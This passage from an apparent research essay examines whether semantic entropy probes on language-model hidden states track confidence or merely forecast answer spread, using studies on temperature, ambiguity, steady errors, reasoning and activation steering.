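A new experiment could steer along the semantic entropy direction instead, but using the probe's weights as that direction could be misleading. Suppose one number in the hidden state is $a = s + n$ and another is $b = n$, where $s$ is the model's uncertainty and $n$ is something else. The probe can recover $s$ by giving $a$ a weight of 1 and $b$ a weight of −1. But when the model becomes more uncertain, only $a$ changes. Steering along the weights would also change $b$, which might affect the output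 in some other way. Steering along the difference between the average hidden states for high-entropy and low-entropy questions avoids this problem if $n$ is unrelated to $s$.

The researchers would add this direction at the token before generation and measure all three kinds of effect. For the question about the 1904 Olympics, they would sample ten answers to calculate semantic entropy, score the hedging in answers to a prompt that permits doubt, and count how often the model searches before answering when searching carries a small penalty. They would also need to try random vectors of the same length, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can make a model stop or produce nonsense.

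Another useful comparison would be with an unsteered model whose sampling temperature is raised until its answers vary as much as the steered model's. If the steered model hedged and searched no more than the unsteered one, the direction would probably control only how much the answers vary. If it hedged and searched more, and steering the other way made it answer hard questions without searching, the direction would have much of the role that a functional account requires of uncertainty.

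## When the spread of samples and confidence in an answer differ

On most trivia questions, a model that is unsure of the answer also gives varied answers. A probe that detected doubt and a probe that predicted the spread of answers would produce nearly the same scores, so researchers can't tell them apart using ordinary test questions. The table lists four cases in which confidence and spread may differ, with the score a semantic entropy probe should give under each interpretation.

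| Case | If the probe reads confidence | If the probe forecasts spread |
|---|---|---|
| The user raises the sampling temperature | No change | Higher |
| The question has many right answers | Low | High |
| The model keeps repeating one wrong answer | Low, if the model is sure of it | Low |
| The model favours no answer until it has reasoned, then reliably reaches one | High | Low |

### Sampling temperature

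The program applies the temperature after the model has computed its hidden states, so the hidden state at the token before generation is the same at every temperature, but the spread of the answers changes. The table below compares two questions. One is the question about the 1904 Olympics, again with one-token answers that have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. On the other, the model splits evenly between two cities.

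| Temperature | Entropy, Olympics question | Entropy, even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.69 |

No probe can account for these changes, because it receives the hidden state and not the temperature. Suppose a probe is trained on answers sampled at temperature 1, with a threshold of 0.75 nats. A good probe gives the Olympics question a high score. If a user then samples at temperature 0.5, the entropy falls to 0.35 nats, below the threshold, but the score stays high, so the forecast is wrong for that user.

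Someone who thinks the probe measures confidence can easily accept this, since changing the temperature doesn't change what the model knows about the 1904 Olympics. Temperature 1 is also arguably the natural setting, because it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), common software for running models reports probabilities calculated at temperature 1, whatever temperature the user samples at.

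Someone who thinks the probe only predicts spread can reply that a constant score across temperatures isn't evidence that the probe measures confidence. Any function of the hidden state would stay constant too, even an estimate of the question's length. Temperature also changes which question has the higher entropy. At temperature 0.5 it is the evenly split question, and at temperature 1 it is the Olympics question. Two perfect probes, trained at these two settings on the same hidden states, would therefore rank the questions in opposite orders. They can't both be ranking them by how unsure the model is, unless being unsure has several aspects. A low temperature gives more weight to how close the runner-up is, and a high temperature gives more weight to how many alternatives there are.

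*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that raising the temperature can lower the entropy of a multi-token output when a program applies the temperature one token at a time. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model begins 90% of its answers with "In", followed by one of 100 equally likely years, and answers "Unknown" the other 10% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 makes "Unknown" more common, which lowers the entropy from 4.47 to 4.02 nats.

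*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measures how much more accurate a model is when its entropy follows a monotone path during reasoning. The gap was 23.1 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1, which doesn't single out a correct temperature. The paper still describes low temperatures as underestimating uncertainty and high ones as adding noise unrelated to it. Researchers often write this way, as if there were a true uncertainty that didn't depend on the temperature.

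One could instead choose the temperature at which the model's shares best match how often it is right. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, fitted a single temperature to questions with known answers for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The fitted temperatures gave more accurate confidence in each meaning than the usual fixed settings and made semantic entropy better at detecting mistakes. But a number can match the facts well and still be a poor measure of credence. If a person has a credence of 0.9 in claims that are true 70% of the time, changing the number to 0.7 makes it more accurate but misreports what the person thinks. Lamb and colleagues also compared seven ways of turning the same sampled answers into confidence in each meaning, such as counting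 answers or adding up their probabilities, and found no single best one.

### Several right answers

A model asked to name a prime number may output 7, 13, 2 and 31 in four runs. Ten different primes would give the highest possible semantic entropy for ten samples, even if the model assigned each one a probability near 1 of being prime. Researchers call uncertainty from this inherent variety aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic.

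Semantic entropy can be high because a model lacks knowledge or because a question has several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that correct answers get higher uncertainty scores when a question has several right answers, so their scores overlap more with those of wrong answers. An ambiguous question can instead lower the score, because a model may settle on the same interpretation every time and appear certain. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a question about a number of levels, where the answer is 256 if it means all the levels and 21 if it means only those before the difficulty stops rising. A model that always answered 256 would have a semantic entropy of 0. The paper concludes that existing uncertainty measures, even in combination, don't separate missing knowledge from inherent variety.

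Ambiguity also differs from the prime number case. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that a fully specified question can still have several valid answers. Clarifying the request for a prime number would not reduce the variety of answers.

Hidden states may contain information that semantic entropy lacks about whether a model is uncertain because it is missing knowledge or because many continuations are valid. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested this with pairs of models from the same family. They ran both models on text from outside their training data and picked tokens at which the smaller model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They treated the smaller model's uncertainty as missing knowledge if the larger model's entropy was close to zero, and as inherent variety if the larger model's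 entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one right continuation, "Sweden", but many words could follow "Vänern is".

A linear probe trained on Wikipedia articles then predicted the label from the smaller model's hidden state. The team balanced the two classes and made each preceding token equally common in both, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that the last token was a full stop. The table gives AUROCs, and its last row uses the smaller model's entropy instead of a probe.

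| Test | LLaMA 7B, labels from 65B | Pythia 1.4B, labels from 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Computer code | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Smaller model's entropy, Wikipedia | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The smaller model's entropy is a poor predictor because the researchers kept it within a narrow range. The probes must therefore use information other than how spread out the next-token probabilities are. This supports the view that hidden states reflect a model's doubts, but it counts against using semantic entropy labels to find those doubts, because the labels put a confident choice among primes in the same class as a wild guess about a birth year.

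Ahdritz and colleagues largely acknowledge the limits of these results. If the larger model also lacks the knowledge, the label is wrong. The test leaves out tokens between the two classes, and including them lowered accuracy for the LLaMA pair from the high 80s to about 75%. The method also works on single tokens, not on the meanings of whole answers. Missing knowledge tended to appear at dates, names and technical terms, so a probe could do well by recognising that a name or date comes next, without detecting what the smaller model knows.

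That worry applies less to their other experiment, because it measures how the model responds to new information. They took a prompt, added one of the model's own likely next tokens, and repeated the prompt after a marker that separates documents. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, the suggestion is a reason to favor that answer, as reading "Chicago" might be for someone unsure where the 1904 Olympics were held. But reading that 13 is prime is no reason to prefer 13 when asked for a prime number. The researchers tried several suggestions at each point and used the lowest resulting entropy as the score.

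In an artificial test, a small model learned to copy suggested answers to questions that had one fixed answer and to ignore them for questions whose answers changed at random. On real text, LLaMA 7B's response to suggestions separated missing knowledge from inherent variety with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for its original entropy. The method failed on the Pythia models, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54. The LLaMA result is modest evidence that a model's uncertainty can affect how it uses information, which is part of the role functional accounts give to credence.

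Probes trained on one kind of uncertainty may not detect the other. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) deliberately made models less knowledgeable and trained uncertainty probes on them. These probes beat an ordinary probe in 11 of 12 settings, while probes trained to recognise ambiguous questions beat it in 8. With only 12 settings, the difference could be due to chance.

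None of the studies discussed here has tried the prime number test on a semantic entropy probe. Researchers would have to train the probe on questions with one right answer each, where doubt and spread usually occur together, and could then apply it to requests for a prime number, a European capital or a colour. If its scores were low although the answers varied, the probe would have learned something closer to doubt than to spread. High scores would be harder to interpret, because the probe might have learned only to recognise questions with many possible answers.

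### Steady errors

When a model confidently repeats one false answer in every sample, a low score from the probe is correct under either interpretation.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied a more revealing kind of steady error, in which the model can also give the right answer. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the collection from which NQ Open comes. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers counted it as knowing the answer if all six were right. About two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one third of the Natural Questions met this criterion.

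The researchers then changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be truthful or giving the model a persona. With these prompts, the models got 4% to 6% of the known answers wrong on TriviaQA and 7% to 14% on Natural Questions. Mistral had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but it answered "the Pacific" when the prompt asked for replies grounded in facts.

The team measured certainty separately by the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated errors from right answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as high-certainty, depending on the model, question set and measure. With semantic entropy, the figures for Mistral were 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions, compared with 23% and 31% for a version trained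 to follow instructions.

These errors made with certainty recurred across prompts more than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, the sets of these errors under two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 27% when certainty was measured by semantic entropy, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Suppose Mistral had placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean in every run with one prompt and in the Pacific in every run with another. Its semantic entropy would be 0 both times. If consistency showed credence, the change in wording would have lowered Mistral's credence in the Indian Ocean from about 1 to about 0 without giving it any evidence about oceans. Coherent credences shouldn't depend on irrelevant wording, so this is a problem for interpreting semantic entropy as confidence. Forecasts of semantic entropy don't have this problem, because spread is a property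 of the whole prompt. Such cases are uncommon. On Natural Questions, Mistral made errors on about 9% of known answers with realistic prompts, and 20% of those errors were certain by semantic entropy, so the problem affects roughly 2% of what it knew.

Another explanation is that the model's internal state still favours the right answer while its output repeats the wrong one. Simhi and colleagues found some evidence for this by pushing the model's internal activity from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The first range covers all errors on known questions, and the model was not certain in most of those cases.

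A classifier trained on hidden states to recognise errors also did nearly as well on errors the model made with high certainty as on other errors, while methods based on the model's certainty did much worse. Those methods did worse partly by definition, because the team selected the high-certainty errors by their certainty scores. But the classifier's result shows that hidden states contain signs of some mistakes that even a perfect forecast of semantic entropy would miss.

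A semantic entropy probe might pick up those signs too. Researchers could test this on questions for which a hundred sampled answers all agree, by comparing the probe's scores when the shared answer is wrong with its scores when the answer is right. A probe that predicts only the spread of samples should score both groups alike, while one that also detects uncertainty the samples don't show should score the wrong answers higher.

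### Answers that a model reaches by reasoning

Someone asked to multiply 17 by 24 may have no idea of the answer but be sure of getting it with pencil and paper. Before starting, they have no particular confidence in 408, but if they worked it out ten times, nearly all their answers would be 408. Present confidence in an answer is therefore different from a forecast of the answer someone will reach later.

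The samples and the confidence can even favour different answers. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people feel sure at first that the ball costs 10 cents, but arrive at 5 cents when they work it out. Their final answers would have little spread, but this wouldn't reveal what they first believed.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several possible answers and asked it to write out its reasoning. The model reached the right answer in 98.7% of 1,040 runs. They also trained a probe to pick the model's final answer from the options, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The probe was right 17.8% of the time, the same as guessing.

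A model that nearly always solves these puzzles correctly gives nearly the same answer every time, so the semantic entropy of its final answers would be close to 0. A semantic entropy probe should therefore give the puzzles low scores if it predicts the spread of final answers. If it instead measures the model's current confidence in an answer, its scores should be high, provided the model doesn't favour any answer when the probe is applied.

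The failed probe alone can't establish that, because it was small and may have missed a preference stored in another form. Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour provides further evidence. It was right 17.8% of the time when it had to answer similar puzzles directly, again no better than guessing, but 51.1% of the time with written reasoning.

A low score from a semantic entropy probe could still reflect a kind of confidence, an expectation of success, but this is different from credence in a particular answer, such as 408. The P(IK) estimates of Kadavath and colleagues are expectations of this kind, since they concern whether the model can answer, not which answer is right. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* cites work by Afzal and colleagues in which probes predict whether a model's written reasoning will succeed.

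### How the likely answer changes during reasoning

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a method for following a model's likely final answer as it writes. They started with one complete response from GPT-3.5. At each token, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. The probability of ending with answer $a$ from position $t$ is then approximately

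$$o_t(a) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, f_{t,w}(a)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $w$ is a possible next token, and $f_{t,w}(a)$ is the share of continuations after $w$ that end with $a$, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model reasoning about the 1904 Olympics writes "Missouri" next with probability 0.75 and "Illinois" with probability 0.25. If 90% of continuations after "Missouri" end with St. Louis and 10% of those after "Illinois" do, the probability of St. Louis is 0.70. As soon as the model writes "Missouri", it rises to 0.90.

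Real responses sometimes change more sharply. On one HotpotQA question, the right answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens. Then the model wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation ended with another actress, Mia Sara. The model's apparent confidence in its final answer rose from about 40% at the first token to nearly 100% at the last. A statistical test detected at least one abrupt change in 43% of responses on MMLU, 32% on HotpotQA and 27% on GSM8K, but none on a simple coin-flip task.

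With only 30 continuations per alternative, some of the smaller changes were noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations on 100 MMLU questions, using two 8-billion-parameter models. The probabilities changed smoothly except at a few forking points, where they still jumped. Only a few tokens therefore have a large effect on the final answer.

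These probabilities describe what the model would conclude after reasoning that it hasn't yet done, so Bigelow and colleagues seem too quick to interpret them as degrees of belief. A 40% chance of ending with Mia Sara could equally come from a model that already leans toward that answer or from one that has no view about the actress and will pick a name at random, then stick to it. The researchers themselves suggest that models may decide what to say as they go, unlike people, who usually have some plan before they speak.

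### Predicting and steering the outcome

The resampling method requires about a million tokens per response, so Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tried to predict the outcome probabilities from single hidden states. They used Llama-3.2-3B and ten multiple-choice algebra problems. At each token of a response, a linear probe predicted the probability of ending with each option from the hidden state. This probe predicts which answers are likely as well as how widely they spread, whereas a semantic entropy probe predicts only the spread.

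They scored the predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the measured probabilities. This divergence is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows with the size of the error. Layers near the middle of the model gave the best predictions.

| Prediction | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's own hidden states, layer 8 | 0.11 |
| Probe on Gemma-2-2B's hidden states for the same text, layer 8 | 0.19 |
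| Always the most common outcome | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.53 |

Gemma reads the same text but doesn't determine how Llama will continue it. Gemma's hidden states still allowed good predictions, so much of the information was in the reasoning Llama had already written. Zur and colleagues attribute Llama's remaining advantage to information about its own future choices. But Gemma is also smaller and may represent the text less well.

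The test is also easier than it looks, because the probe seems to have been trained on some tokens of a response and tested on others from the same response. Outcome probabilities barely change between forking points, so a probe can do well by recognising which part of the text a token comes from and repeating the value it learned for neighbouring tokens. Testing the probe on new problems would remove that advantage.

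In a separate experiment, the team steered the model towards a chosen answer. They collected 500 responses that ended with that answer and 500 that ended with another, and took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. They then added this vector at every token from a given position onwards and counted how many of ten continuations reached the chosen answer. They measured steering success as the increase over the rate without steering.

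One problem asked for the percentage profit or loss on a book. The right answer was a 3% profit, but the model ended with a 3% loss. Steering the model towards the profit answer worked fairly well until token 114, where the model wrote "loss", and then almost stopped working. Across four problems where the model was unsure, the average correlation between steering success and the normal probability of the chosen answer was 0.64, with both on logarithmic scales.

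Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer before it has committed to an answer. Their steering results are causal evidence that hidden states affect which answer the model reaches, but they don't establish that hidden states encode how confident the model is. Once the word "loss" is in the text, the model can use it when generating every later token, so steering could fail because of what the model has already written rather than because it has become more confident. The steering vector also came from late in the responses, when the answer had probably already appeared.

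Probing during reasoning has a related problem, because the model also uses its hidden states to produce the next few words. In their puzzle experiment, Han, Kim and Jeon looked at points where Qwen was about to name a wrong option and hadn't yet mentioned the right one. A probe identified the option it was about to name 96.6% of the time. A similar probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. At such points, a probe that seems to detect a preferred answer may only be detecting the next option to be named. But with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, and a probe that could use all the reasoning so far, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option.

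Researchers can also test directly whether a model has reached an answer yet. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trains a probe to label each sentence of a model's reasoning as containing no guess, an intermediate guess or a final guess. Semantic entropy has no equivalent of "no guess" because it only measures how the finished answers vary.

The original semantic entropy probes mostly avoid this difficulty, because Kossen and colleagues asked for a brief answer or a single sentence with no reasoning first. When a model reasons at length, a probe reading the hidden state at the end of a question could be predicting the spread of answers the model would give immediately or the spread it would give after reasoning. Researchers could train a probe on trivia questions, where the two spreads should be similar, and then test it on multiplication problems such as 17 × 24. If its scores followed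 the spread of immediate answers, the probe would be closer to a measure of the model's current confidence than to a forecast of its confidence after reasoning, and the reverse would hold if they followed the spread of reasoned answers.
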